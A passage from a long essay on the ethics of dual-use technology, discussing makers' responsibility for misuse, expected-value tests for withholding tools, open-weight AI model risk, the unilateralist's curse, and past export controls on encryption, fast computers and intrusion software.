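- The good effect comes directly from the act, and not from the bad effect.
- The good effect is important enough to compensate for the bad one.

Uniacke gives the example of a driver whose brakes fail on a hill. Swerving will save children on a crossing but will probably hit a pedestrian who has just stepped off the kerb. The driver is permitted to swerve because hitting the pedestrian is not part of the plan, which would work just as well if the pedestrian jumped clear. Using another person as a human shield to save the children would be different, because that plan works only if the person is in the way of the harm. People who judge acts entirely by their results reject this distinction and would ask only how many people each choice is likely to save.

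The inventor of a cheap fertiliser process seems to meet the first three conditions easily, and the fourth requires weighing expected benefits against expected harms. But Uniacke thinks the doctrine was made for a different kind of case. The driver knows that the harm is very likely, and it follows directly from turning the wheel. Someone who publishes a discovery often can't estimate the chance of misuse, and the harm happens only if another person freely chooses to cause it. The doctrine gives little guidance on how much difference that person's choice should make.

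Uniacke compares several cases to work out when people are responsible for what someone else does. In one, the Gestapo threatens to kill a hostage unless someone reveals where a Jewish family is hiding. A person who keeps silent can foresee the killing but hasn't given the Gestapo the means to do it. In another, someone takes a job as a bartender, knowing that sooner or later a customer will probably drive home drunk and hurt somebody. Uniacke considers the bartender closest to the maker of a dual-use technology, because the bartender supplies what the customer misuses. She concludes that people are responsible for what someone else does if they could reasonably foresee it and provided the means or opportunity. By "responsible" she means that they must take the harm into account beforehand and be able to justify what they did. They also have a stronger duty than a bystander to try to prevent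 it.

By that test, nearly everyone who makes a successful general tool is responsible for some of its misuse. The developers of a popular compiler can be as sure that somebody will use it to write malware as the bartender can be that somebody will drive drunk. But a bartender can see who has had too much and stop serving them, while the compiler's developers never meet most of their users. The developers have the same kind of duty, but it requires much less of them because they can do so little to prevent misuse.

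### What should a maker have foreseen?

John Forge, who proposed the weapons-based definition of dual use described earlier, holds scientists to a higher standard. In his chapter of the same book, he argues that people are responsible for what they foresee as well as what they intend, and sometimes for what they should have foreseen but didn't. If a passenger falls out of an open carriage door, a railway guard who didn't notice the door is to blame, but another passenger who didn't notice it is not, because checking the doors is the guard's job. Forge argues that looking ahead is likewise part of a scientist's job, because everyone now knows that research can profoundly affect people's lives.

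Forge doesn't expect scientists to foresee every use of their work. Isaac Newton could not have known all the uses of the theory of gravity. But in early 1939 Leo Szilard urged the French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie not to publish measurements that bore on whether a nuclear chain reaction was possible, and Joliot-Curie published them anyway. Forge calls this irresponsible even though the figures were inaccurate, because he thinks responsibility depends on what Joliot-Curie could have foreseen when he published. Forge also observes that scientists already have to predict the benefits of their work when they apply for grants, and he sees no reason why they couldn't predict the harms too.

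A maker who could have foreseen a specific misuse bears more responsibility than one who knew only that some users would be criminals. Any maker of a general tool can easily predict that someone will misuse it, so that prediction alone doesn't put the maker in Joliot-Curie's position. Szilard, by contrast, had in mind a particular weapon, a government that might build it, and a set of measurements that would help.

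Forge is less convincing about benefits. He proposes that researchers should justify a dual-use project as if the bad use were its main purpose, and then offer the good use as a reason not to abandon it. Only good uses that prevent harm count. Synthetic fertiliser passes this test because it prevents hunger. But many general tools mainly save people time or give them pleasure, and it isn't clear that a word processor prevents much harm. Taken literally, the test would let a small risk of misuse outweigh any amount of convenience. Forge was thinking of research that might contribute to weapons, where the high stakes make such strictness more reasonable.

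### When thousands of people make it

Forge's railway guard is one person with one job, but a general tool may have thousands of makers. In the same collection, the philosopher Seumas Miller explains how they can share responsibility. If five men each stab a sixth man once and he dies, each is fully responsible for the death, even though no single wound was necessary or sufficient to kill him. But Miller thinks each of the many scientists who worked on the Human Genome Project may have only a small, partial responsibility for what they achieved together, because each made a tiny contribution over a long period.

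The two groups also had different aims. The stabbers' common aim was to harm their victim, while the genome scientists' was to map human genes, so someone who later misused the map would be acting outside the scientists' project. Miller says that people in the scientists' position may have diminished responsibility for the harm, or none at all if it was unlikely, lay in the distant future and depended on the choices of many other people.

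Makers of general tools still have a responsibility to take precautions. Miller holds that people should not foreseeably give the means to do great harm to others who would use them, although he allows exceptions, such as arming the police. He also distinguishes responsibility for a harm from responsibility for failing to guard against it, and says that many dual-use cases involve the second kind. This seems right for most general tools. A volunteer who fixed one bug in an encryption library is not really an accomplice of the Hive ransomware gang, but the people who run such a project can reasonably expect to be asked what precautions they considered.

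When responsibility is shared so widely, everyone may leave the precautions to someone else. Williams-Jones, in *When Intent Isn't Enough*, suggests asking who can notice a risk and what they can do about it. Those people may have had no part in inventing the technology. In the London fertiliser plot, staff at a storage depot noticed the danger and called the police.

### Would someone else have made it?

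Makers often say that if they had refused, someone else would have made the same thing. When Andy Matuschak, who designs experimental software for reading and learning, was deciding whether to build new programs on AI models, one person gave him a version of this argument, telling him "you're just not that important" (Matuschak, 2023, *Ethics of AI-based invention*). He agreed that his direct effect on the speed of AI progress would be tiny. But he thought his indirect effect might be larger, because young designers copy his work and the companies that copy it attract investors.

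The excuse that someone else would have released the tool anyway is partly sound when it concerns consequences. Suppose that a new tool will lead to 10 deaths a year and save 100 lives a year, and that if its inventor refuses to release it, a rival will release an identical tool one year later. The inventor's choice then affects only the first year's 10 deaths and 100 lives saved, because the later ones would have happened anyway. The excuse therefore removes most of the credit as well as most of the blame. An inventor can't consistently claim to have saved thousands of lives while dismissing the deaths as inevitable. The excuse also doesn't make a harmful tool beneficial. If the tool instead led to 100 deaths a year and saved 10 lives, releasing it a year early would cause a net loss of 90 lives.

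In practice the rival's version is never quite the same and may never appear, so the inventor, in Thomas Douglas's terms, exchanges one gamble for another. That can be a good reason to go ahead if the likely rival is more careless, or to wait if the rival would add safeguards. The expectation that others will build the technology can also be self-fulfilling. If five laboratories are able to build something dangerous and each goes ahead because it expects the others to, all five will build it, although none would have if they had agreed to stop. The scientists who warned against mirror life sought such an agreement while few people had the necessary skills, but it would be hopeless to seek one among everyone able to write a compiler.

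Many people deny that "someone else would have done it" is any excuse for taking part in a wrong. A getaway driver can't escape conviction by proving that the gang had another driver ready. The philosopher Bernard Williams made the same point in 1973 with George, an unemployed chemist who hates chemical and biological weapons. George is offered a job developing them and learns that if he refuses, it will go to a more enthusiastic chemist. If only results matter, he should take the job and work slowly. Williams thought it also mattered that George himself would be making the weapons, and that he had built his life around opposing them. Critics reply that by refusing, George would put his own integrity ahead of the people whom the other chemist's weapons might kill.

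Matuschak worried about this too, and asked whether using AI models would make him "party to something essentially noxious". But a person can be party to a wrong only if there is one. The getaway driver knows about the robbery, and George knows what the laboratory makes. Someone who writes a compiler usually knows of no particular crime, so there is much less complicity to excuse. The excuse therefore seems to fail when makers need it most, when they know what their work is for.

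### Rotblat and Wheeler

Two physicists who worked on the first atomic bomb knew what it was for but came to opposite conclusions about their part in it. Joseph Rotblat joined the Manhattan Project because he feared that Germany would build a bomb first, and he thought only the threat of retaliation could stop Hitler from using it. He explained why he left in a 1985 essay, part of which the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History publishes as *Rotblat Account*. As he remembered it, the project's director, General Leslie Groves, said at a dinner in March 1944 that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union, then an American ally. When Rotblat learned late that year that Germany had given up its own project, he asked to leave, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

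Holdren, in *Retrospective*, calls Rotblat the only scientist to leave the Manhattan Project on moral grounds once it was clear that Germany would not get the bomb. Others had also joined because they feared a German bomb, but they stayed. The reason they gave Rotblat most often was scientific curiosity about whether the calculations were right. Some hoped the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. He believed that most scientists weren't troubled by moral questions and were content to let other people decide how to use their work.

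Rotblat's departure didn't slow the Manhattan Project, and Nielsen says that Rotblat knew it wouldn't. If only the effect on the bomb counts, leaving achieved nothing. Rotblat later helped found the Pugwash conferences, where Western and Soviet scientists discussed nuclear weapons from 1957, and Nielsen credits the conferences with helping to bring about the treaties that followed. But Rotblat couldn't have foreseen this in 1944, so it can't be what made leaving right. Some of his later influence may also have come from having joined the project. In *The Early Days of Pugwash*, published in Physics Today, he recalls that Bertrand Russell asked him to chair the press conference for a manifesto against nuclear war because he was the only signatory who had worked on the Manhattan Project.

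A better argument for his decision is that his reason for making the bomb no longer applied. He had accepted a terrible risk to deter Hitler from using a German bomb, and by the end of 1944 Germany had no bomb to use. A good reason for making something dangerous can stop applying, and most of his colleagues did not check whether theirs still did.

John Wheeler regretted that the Manhattan Project hadn't gone faster. While he was working on the reactors that made its plutonium, his brother Joe, a soldier in Italy who had guessed what he was doing, sent him a postcard that said only "Hurry up". Joe died in combat in 1944. Nautilus' *Haunted by His Brother, He Revolutionized Physics* quotes Wheeler's memoir, in which he wrote that having the bomb a year sooner would have saved 15 million lives, including Joe's, and that he could probably have persuaded the people in charge to start earlier.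 The figure assumes a bomb in the summer of 1944 would have ended the war almost at once, which nobody can know.

Still, Wheeler's reasoning is hard to dismiss. If makers are responsible for the foreseeable harm of making something, perhaps they are also responsible for the foreseeable harm of delaying it. Forge would answer that the two duties aren't equal, because he thinks morality forbids people to do harm but only encourages them to prevent it. This is partly because everyone can refrain from harming others, but nobody can help them all. Someone who finds that distinction unconvincing will take Wheeler's regret seriously. Nielsen admires both Wheeler and Rotblat and thinks Rotblat was right, though he isn't certain. Rotblat had doubts too, and wrote forty years later that he couldn't guarantee he would act differently if a similar situation arose.

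After the war Rotblat moved into medical physics, because the bomb had convinced him that even pure research is soon put to practical use, and he wanted to choose how his own was used. Galston decided that no choice of topic could keep a scientist's work from doing harm. Rotblat's plan is more likely to work for someone developing a treatment for one disease than for someone building a tool that everybody will use.

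### A compiler, a fertiliser process and a missile part

Comparing three makers helps show which facts matter most. One develops a compiler, one invents a process for making fertiliser, and one designs a guidance part for a particular missile.

| | Compiler | Fertiliser process | Missile part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the maker foresee harm? | Yes, but not who will do it or how | Yes, if chemists already know how to make explosives from the product | Yes, in detail |
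| How specific is the product to harmful uses? | Hardly at all | Slightly, and more so in wartime | Almost entirely |
| What has to happen before anyone gets hurt? | Someone writes a harmful program and spreads it | Someone turns the product into explosives and uses them | Someone fires the missile |
| What safeguards does the maker have? | Very few after release | Few, but sellers can check buyers | Choosing the customer or refusing the work |

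All three can foresee some harm, so foreseeability alone doesn't separate them. The missile part differs mainly because it has hardly any other use. Its designer can't point to many harmless customers or call the damage a side effect, since the missile's purpose is to destroy targets. The designer isn't necessarily doing wrong, because an army may need the missile to defend its country. Miller would probably accept that justification, while Forge thinks weapons research is almost never justified. But the designer must justify the missile's purpose, whereas the compiler's developers have to justify only making a tool that a few people will abuse.

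A maker's closeness to the harm matters partly because the people in between make their own choices. Closer makers also tend to have more knowledge of the use and more control over it, and both can change while the product stays the same. In 1909 Haber could have foreseen that some of his ammonia would go into explosives, but fertiliser was an enormous and obvious use for it. In the autumn of 1914 Bosch promised the German government that BASF would convert its ammonia into nitrate for munitions. The company then knew its customer and the purpose, so its position was much closer to that of the maker of the missile part. Haber himself organised the German army's first large chlorine attack, at Ypres in April 1915, and his responsibility for that doesn't depend on how we judge the makers of general tools.

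Makers of equally general tools can differ in the safeguards available to them. A compiler's developers can't see what it translates on someone else's computer, and if they added a check for malware, users of an open-source compiler could remove it. A company that runs an AI coding model on its own servers can see what people ask for, refuse some requests and close accounts. On Uniacke's account, the company should therefore do more to prevent misuse than the compiler's developers, although both tools help with almost any program. If the company releases the model's weights, it gives up most of that control, so it has to think more about misuse beforehand.

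When courts have tried suppliers of products with ordinary uses, they have looked closely at what each defendant knew. In 2005 a Dutch court convicted the trader Frans van Anraat of complicity in war crimes for selling Iraq an industrial chemical that Saddam Hussein's government made into mustard gas. It acquitted him of complicity in genocide because the prosecution hadn't proved that he knew of any genocidal intent. In 1946 a British military court in Hamburg tried three men from a firm that had supplied Zyklon B, a pesticide, to Auschwitz. It sentenced the owner, Bruno Tesch, and his deputy to death for supplying the gas knowing that the SS was using it to kill people. It acquitted the third man, a technician named Joachim Drosihn. The court's legal adviser had told the judges to consider whether Drosihn was in a position to influence or prevent the sales, and there was no evidence that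 he was.

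## When does the risk of misuse justify holding a tool back?

Drosihn apparently couldn't have stopped the sales, but many makers can prevent misuse of a tool by not releasing it. Holding it back also keeps it from the people who would have used it well, who are usually the great majority. Whether that is justified depends on how much good and harm the tool would do, and how likely each is.

Thomas Douglas describes a systematic way to weigh benefits against risks in his chapter of Rappert and Selgelid's collection. For each option, the decision-maker multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. The best option is the one with the highest total, or expected value. Douglas's example is an imaginary influenza experiment with a 50% chance of leading to a vaccine that saves 5,000 lives and a 5% chance of leading to a terrorist attack that kills 100,000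 people. The expected benefit is 2,500 lives and the expected loss is 5,000, so the scientist should not do the experiment, even though the vaccine is ten times as likely as the attack. If the chance of an attack were 2%, the expected loss would be 2,000 lives and she should go ahead.

Douglas doesn't think people should follow this procedure mechanically. Counting lives, or even years of healthy life, leaves out losses such as the privacy people would give up after an attack. The probabilities may be little more than guesses, and a careful calculation takes time and expertise. Some philosophers also think it is right to avoid a large risk even when the expected values are equal, or that a harm should count for less if someone else chooses to cause it. Douglas replies that expected values can still be a rough guide, and that people should have a reason for departing from them. This modest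 claim is hard to reject, because people who decide without numbers still rely on guesses about how likely and how bad the outcomes are.

### A simple test

For a single tool and a single kind of disaster, the comparison can be quite short. Restraint is worth it if

p(1 - r)H > L

Here p is the chance each year that someone uses the tool to cause the disaster, H is the number of people the disaster would kill, and L is the number of lives the tool would otherwise save each year. The term r is the share of misusers who would switch to another tool and do the same harm. It matters because holding the tool back prevents only disasters that wouldn't have happened anyway.

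Suppose a tool saves 500 lives a year, and there is a 1% chance each year that someone will use it to kill 10,000 people. If 90% of misusers would switch to something else, holding the tool back prevents an average of 0.01 × 0.1 × 10,000 = 10 deaths a year but loses the 500 lives the tool would have saved, so the maker should release it. But if the disaster would kill 10 million people and only half of misusers would switch, holding it back saves an average of 0.01 × 0.5 × 10,000,000 = 50,000 lives a year, a hundred times as many as the tool would save.

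The second result looks decisive, but different guesses about p or r can reverse it:

| Yearly chance of disaster (p) | Share who would switch (r) | Deaths in a disaster (H) | Lives saved per year by restraint | Worth losing 500 lives a year? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 10,000 | 10 | No |
| 1% | 50% | 10 million | 50,000 | Yes |
| 0.005% | 50% | 10 million | 250 | No |
| 1% | 99.9% | 10 million | 100 | No |

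Nobody can look up p for a disaster that has never happened. In Luca Righetti's estimate for an AI-assisted epidemic, the top of the 90% range was 85 times the bottom. But such uncertainty doesn't always matter. In the first case, restraint would save only 100 lives a year even if no misuser could switch, so we don't need to know r.

Experience may not settle the matter either. In the second case, holding the tool back has only a 0.5% chance of preventing a disaster in any given year. After 50 years, there is a 78% chance that it has prevented no disasters, while 25,000 people have died whom the tool would have saved. The people who held it back would then look foolish, even though their decision was right given these numbers.

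The test treats restraint as permanent, but a delay can do much less harm. Suppose defenders could protect everyone from the disaster within a year. A permanent ban would lead to 500 deaths every year, even after the danger had passed, while a one-year delay would lead to 500 in total. The delay helps only if defenders can prepare without the tool or get early access to it. The test also depends on the restriction keeping the tool from misusers, which past restrictions have not always done.

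### Marginal risk

A tool's marginal risk is the harm it adds beyond what people could already do with other tools. Much of the recent argument about this risk concerns open-weight AI models. The *International AI Safety Report* (January 2025) described a broad consensus that people should judge the risks of openness this way, by comparing a model with closed models and other existing technologies.

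Agreement on what to measure hasn't settled how large the risk is. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) concludes that it is still unclear how much risk open-weight models add compared with closed ones. One reason is that most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with the alternatives, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. The framework is a joint project of the safety organisation Concordia AI and Z.ai, which releases the open-weight GLM models and so has an interest in the outcome. It proposes the heaviest scrutiny for open-weight models that surpass the best closed ones and much lighter checks for those well behind.

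A closed model is less useful to a criminal than an equally capable open-weight one, because its developer keeps some control over how people use it. Tse and colleagues therefore want evaluators to test open-weight models with their safeguards removed, and to treat them as dangerous at a lower level of capability. They point out that one skilled team can remove the safeguards and publish the result for everyone else. But safeguards on closed models can fail too, as most of the novices in the study of computer-based biology problems found, so a closed model can substitute for an open-weight one to the extent that misusers can get what they want from it.

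Whether to hold a tool back also depends on who might misuse it. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* compares a harmful project to a gate, and a person's money, skills and equipment to a ladder with some rungs missing. A model that adds one rung greatly helps someone who needs only that rung, but makes little difference to a state laboratory that can already reach the gate or an amateur who needs ten more.

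Substitutes for an open-weight model can also disappear. A company can strengthen a closed model's safeguards or withdraw the model, but nobody can recall weights that people have downloaded. Comparing an open-weight model with its substitutes on the day of release may therefore understate the risk it adds later, or overstate that risk if better models soon make it irrelevant.

Bengio and colleagues warn that a series of small risks can add up to a large one. Suppose each new model raises the yearly chance of disaster by a tenth, and each developer compares its model only with the one before. No single release looks alarming, but after 25 releases the chance is more than ten times what it was. Tse and colleagues recommend regular reviews of the cumulative trend. These can reveal the problem, but holding back the 26th model won't undo the first 25. Similarly, if two companies release equivalent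 models in the same week, each can truthfully say that withholding its own would have made almost no difference. Marginal risk is the right measure for one developer making one decision, but it can mislead a government setting policy for all developers.

Developers also have to weigh the benefits of openness. With an open-weight model, a hospital can keep patient data on its own computers, and speakers of a small language can adapt the model to it. Tse and colleagues cite Bengio and colleagues for the view that such benefits may outweigh the added risk, but Bengio and colleagues say this only about models "not capable enough to be dangerous". People disagree about whether the strongest models fit that description.

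### Precaution

Some people respond to this much uncertainty by appealing to the precautionary principle. Steve Clarke compares several versions of it in another chapter of Rappert and Selgelid's collection. Under the weak version in the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, governments should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. In terms of the test, this means only that a lack of proof of the danger doesn't make p zero, which is hard to dispute.

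The Wingspread Statement of 1998 is more demanding, because it puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes a risky activity. AI companies followed similar reasoning in 2025, when they added safeguards against biological misuse without waiting for proof of danger. That was reasonable, since adding safeguards was presumably a much smaller sacrifice than withholding the models. But if developers had to prove a tool was safe before releasing it, few general tools would pass, because nobody can prove that a compiler will never help a criminal.

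The declaration of a 1994 European conference called "Seas at Risk" contains a strong version of the precautionary principle. Under this version, if the worst case is serious enough, even a small doubt about an activity's safety justifies stopping it, whatever its benefits.

Clarke's main objection is that the strong principle often forbids every option, including doing nothing. Suppose a country is running short of electricity. Nuclear power stations might have accidents, burning more fossil fuel would worsen climate change, and persuading people to use less might cause unrest. Applied consistently, the principle rules out all three. Clarke thinks people rarely notice this because they apply it only to the danger that comes most easily to mind. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying. By one estimate he cites, this caused about 350 extra road deaths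 in three months, more than the 266 deaths he counts aboard the four hijacked planes.

Delaying a tool can also lead to deaths. If scientists don't develop a vaccine because someone might misuse the research, people go on dying of the disease. In the earlier example, delaying the tool by ten years would lead to 5,000 deaths. These deaths are easier to ignore than deaths in an attack, because nobody can identify the people the tool would have saved.

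Someone who favours the strong principle could reserve it for disasters people could never recover from. Later generations still benefit from a vaccine that comes ten years late, but nobody benefits from anything after human extinction, which is a good reason to give extinction enormous weight. However, when the same tool might either cause or prevent such a disaster, as advanced biology might, releasing it and holding it back both have an unacceptable worst case. The only way to choose is then to compare how likely those worst cases are.

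### Would the same reasoning have stopped farming?

The world would be far worse off without programming languages, farming and biology, even though criminals write malware in ordinary programming languages, armies have used fertiliser chemistry to make explosives, and biologists have built weapons. If an argument for holding a tool back because of the risk of misuse would also have ruled out these technologies, it must be wrong somewhere. ECIPE's *In Defense of Machines*, a think-tank blog post about the European Union's AI rules, makes the related point that governments regulated particular uses of steam and computers, such as railways, rather than the technologies themselves.

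This objection shows that a tool's usefulness for harm isn't enough reason to withhold it. It doesn't defeat the test, which also takes into account what people would lose without the tool. The opposite mistake is to assume that harmless uses automatically excuse harmful ones. In *Moral and Legal Responsibility for General-Purpose Technologies*, Grimmelmann and Widder ask why other uses should override the harm at all. Under the test, the harm still counts, but other uses can outweigh it if they do enough good.

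The usual reply to the objection is that dangerous technologies differ from ordinary ones in the scale of the possible harm, in how easily misusers could switch to something else, and in whether anyone can reverse a release. The security researcher Nicholas Carlini relies on scale in *Are large language models worth it?* (2025). He would never restrict hammers or debuggers (programs for finding mistakes in code), but he doesn't think just anyone should be free to enrich uranium in a garage, because the potential harm is so great.

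Reversibility is less useful for deciding which tools to hold back. Nobody could have recalled the first programming languages once programmers had copied them, and withdrawing synthetic fertiliser is impractical now that billions of people depend on it. Releasing both was still right. Reversibility matters when the possible harm is very large and its probability, p, is unknown. A company can then release a closed AI model cautiously and withdraw it if the estimate of p proves too low, but it can't withdraw published weights.

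The availability of substitutes is also an unreliable guide. The first tool of its kind has no close substitute, so the test would be hardest on pioneering inventions. This wouldn't have mattered much for the first compilers, since programmers could still write in assembly language and early computers could do only limited damage. It could matter a great deal for a more powerful invention.

The decision therefore depends mostly on scale, which people often learn only afterwards. If historians are right that Germany couldn't have fought until 1918 without synthetic ammonia, the Haber-Bosch process prolonged a war that was killing roughly two million soldiers a year, before it had done much to feed anyone. Someone who counted only the first ten years might have concluded that BASF should never have built the plant, which over a century would have been a terrible mistake. People could have foreseen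 the benefit, because the chemist William Crookes had warned in 1898 that the world would run short of wheat unless chemists learned to use nitrogen from the air. But the result depends heavily on how far ahead one looks, and the benefits of a general tool often take decades to appear. The objection is right to the extent that people who apply the test to such tools will tend to undercount L.

The reply works well in biology. The field as a whole easily passes the test, since vaccination ended smallpox, which by common estimates killed about 300 million people in the twentieth century. A single project can still fail the test. Mirror bacteria are the clearest example, because H could be enormous and L seems small. Biologists can give up that project without giving up the rest of biology.

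The reply is much less helpful for a broad tool whose worst use is in dispute, such as an AI model. Carlini wrote in November 2025 that language models still seemed like tools to him, but that it would be irresponsible to say he would never class them with weapons. He suggests that people decide in advance what would change their minds. Someone might, for instance, support open release only as long as models can't easily help a person make something as harmful as a nuclear weapon. Such a commitment makes it harder to relax the limit after a popular model has exceeded it, though it doesn't supply the missing numbers.

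### The unilateralist's curse

Several developers can often release much the same tool, and a release by any one of them is enough to make it available for misuse. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show why this leads to too many releases even if everyone means well. Suppose five laboratories independently make the same dangerous discovery, and each will publish if it thinks the benefits exceed the harm. Their estimates differ, so the most optimistic laboratory in effect decides for all five, and it is also the one most likely to have overestimated the benefits.

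In their model, each agent estimates the true value of a release with some random error, and goes ahead if the estimate is above zero. Suppose the true value is -1, so the release would do harm, and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A single agent wrongly goes ahead 16% of the time. If several agents err independently, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 50% with four agents, 58% with five and 97% with twenty.

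Bostrom and his co-authors give the example of Thomas Austin, a wealthy landowner who had a dozen or two rabbits sent from England to Australia in 1859, expecting them to do little harm. Many other people could have introduced wild rabbits but hadn't. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. One person's decision was also enough to defeat Szilard's plea for secrecy in 1939, when Joliot-Curie chose to publish.

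Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position should be less willing to act alone. They can share their evidence, follow existing rules or take a vote. If they can't communicate, each can require a larger expected benefit before acting. American biologists acted collectively in 1974, when they paused research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources. They resumed after scientists agreed on safety guidelines at a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975.

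The post *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* objects that people mistake the unilateralist's curse for a flaw that affects all collective action. Agents who realise that they may be the most optimistic can allow for that. Bostrom and his colleagues accept this for ideally rational agents, but doubt that most people could do the necessary calculations.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* raises a more serious doubt, based on the original paper's discussion of history. Bostrom and his co-authors admit that it is "not at all clear" whether their principle would have done more good than harm in the past. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret American study of the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with access would presumably have voted against it. Bostrom and his co-authors reply that people may be more likely to remember rebels who turned out to be right.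 They also suggest that scholars used to defer too much to authority, so the curse may have been a useful correction. That correction is less necessary now that scientists win prizes for being first.

The curse also works in reverse, because when any one of several people can block a project, the most pessimistic one decides. If a tool's true value is +1 and its maker needs permission from each of five regulators who make the same kind of errors as before, the chance that at least one wrongly refuses is 58%. So requiring more approvals isn't always better. A majority vote among the five would be wrong only about 3% of the time, whether the tool was good or bad.

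Those figures depend on people's errors being independent. Developers who read the same studies will tend to make the same mistakes, which weakens the curse but also makes voting less useful. Developers also profit from their releases, so their errors are probably biased towards release. A vote binds only those who accept the result, and if one developer releases an equivalent tool anyway, r rises towards 1 for all the others. They then give up almost as much as before by holding back, but prevent very little.

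## What happened when a single general tool was restricted?

Nobody can measure r, the share of misusers who would switch to another tool, before a restriction begins, but past restrictions give some idea of it. Governments and programmers have tried to limit encryption, fast computers, hacking tools, ordinary software and AI chips. For each attempt, we can ask what the rule limited, who could get around it, what legitimate users lost, and how it ended.

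### Encryption

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Banks, spies and drug dealers all rely on it. In the early 1990s the US government classed most encryption software as a munition, so companies needed a licence to export it. From 1992 officials readily approved products with keys of up to 40 bits.

Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. A 40-bit key has 2^40 possible values, or about 1.1 trillion, and a computer that tests a million keys a second can try them all in under 13 days. At the same speed, a 56-bit key would take about 2,300 years. Netscape offered Americans a web browser with 128-bit keys and gave everyone else a 40-bit version. In 1995 a French student, Damien Doligez, broke one of the international version's keys in eight days using idle time on his institute's computers.

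People who wanted strong encryption could get it without much trouble. In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon appeared abroad. Federal investigators investigated him for about three years, then dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him. The export rules didn't cover printed books, so in 1997 volunteers in Europe imported more than 6,000 printed pages of PGP's source code and scanned them back into a working program. Foreign companies also sold encryption, and a 1999 George Washington University survey counted 805 products from 35 countries outside the United States.

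The limit mostly affected people who used whatever came with their software. Netscape's stronger browser was so inconvenient to get that most Americans ended up with the weak one. Some of the damage outlasted the rule. Princeton CITP's *FREAK Attack* (2015) explains that the designers of SSL, the system that secured web connections, let either side ask for a weak "export mode" so that products could comply. Many servers, including the one for the US National Security Agency's public website, still supported it in 2015, when researchers showed that an attacker could trick some browsers into using it and then break the key with about $100 of rented computing. According to InfoconDB's *A Retrospective on the Use of Export Cryptography*, attacks that exploited leftover export encryption affected up to 37% of the secure web servers that browsers trusted that year.

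A lawsuit often credited with ending the controls put pressure on the government but never produced a binding appeals ruling against them. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, sued the government in 1995 because he needed a licence to publish an encryption program he had written. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* covers the whole case. In 1996 a judge ruled for the first time that source code counts as speech under the First Amendment, and in May 1999 an appeals court upheld a later ruling in Bernstein's favour. Judge Fletcher wrote that the regulations gave officials "boundless discretion" over scientific expression. But the court withdrew that decision so that more judges could rehear the case, and the government changed the rules before they did. Bernstein lost in 2003, when the original judge held that he no longer had standing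 to sue.

Commerce and computing power probably mattered at least as much. In 1996 President Clinton moved commercial encryption off the munitions list and let companies export 56-bit products if they promised to add a way to recover the keys. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, found a 56-bit key in 56 hours with a machine that cost about $250,000. Within months the government dropped the key-recovery condition. In January 2000 the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) allowed companies to export any encryption product to non-government users outside a few embargoed countries.

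For most of a decade, the controls kept the encryption in ordinary exported products weak enough for a well-equipped intelligence agency to break, which was presumably part of the aim. What the NSA learned that way is secret. But a careful terrorist could have used PGP, so r was probably close to 1 for the people the NSA most wanted to overhear.

### Fast computers

The United States also limited exports of fast computers, because they help with designing nuclear weapons and breaking codes. Officials measured speed in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. Exports above a threshold needed a licence, and the threshold was lowest for countries they worried about, such as China and Russia. (They barred nearly all exports to a few others, such as North Korea.) They had to keep raising it:

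| Date of announcement | Threshold for China, Russia and similar countries (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| October 1995 | 2,000 for military buyers, 7,000 for civilian buyers |
| July 1999 | 6,500 and 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 12,500 and 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 for both |
| January 2001 | 85,000 for both |
| January 2002 | 190,000 for both |

The military threshold rose 95-fold in a little over six years, doubling about every 11 months. It rose faster than chips improved because officials were partly catching up with machines already on sale, and partly admitting that buyers could link many ordinary computers to do the work of a fast one. India had shown earlier that a refusal could backfire. After the United States declined to sell it a powerful Cray supercomputer in the 1980s, the Indian government set up its own laboratory, which in 1991 finished a machine built from many linked processors.

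In 1998 a Russian subsidiary of IBM pleaded guilty to illegally selling computers that went to a nuclear weapons laboratory, and it paid $8.5 million. For manufacturers that followed the rules, the main problem was delay. Congress required a 180-day wait before an increase in the threshold took effect, and in that time chips whose speed doubles every 18 months get 26% faster. Apple's Power Mac G4, a desktop computer, was over the limit when it went on sale in 1999. Apple advertised it as the first personal computer that the US government had classified as a weapon.

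By 2002 the rule restricted almost nothing that ordinary businesses bought. Officials replaced MTOPS with a new measure in 2006 and have kept raising the limit since, but the rule still covers supercomputers.

### Intrusion software

After the Arab uprisings of 2011, activists found that European companies had sold spyware to repressive governments. In 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed to control exports of systems for making, delivering and operating "intrusion software", and of the know-how for developing it. Intrusion software gets past a computer's protections to take data or change how a program runs.

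Researchers who look for software flaws do much the same work. When the US government proposed its version of the rule in May 2015, they objected that they might need a licence to explain a flaw to the foreign company whose product had it. Google said it might have to apply for tens of thousands of licences. Later that year, Hewlett-Packard withdrew its sponsorship of a hacking contest in Tokyo after its lawyers looked at the rules.

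Happe and colleagues note that the United States declined to adopt the controls as first written and that members then narrowed them. In December 2017, the members exempted know-how that people exchange to report flaws or respond to attacks. The United States put the revised version into force in March 2022, more than eight years after the original agreement.

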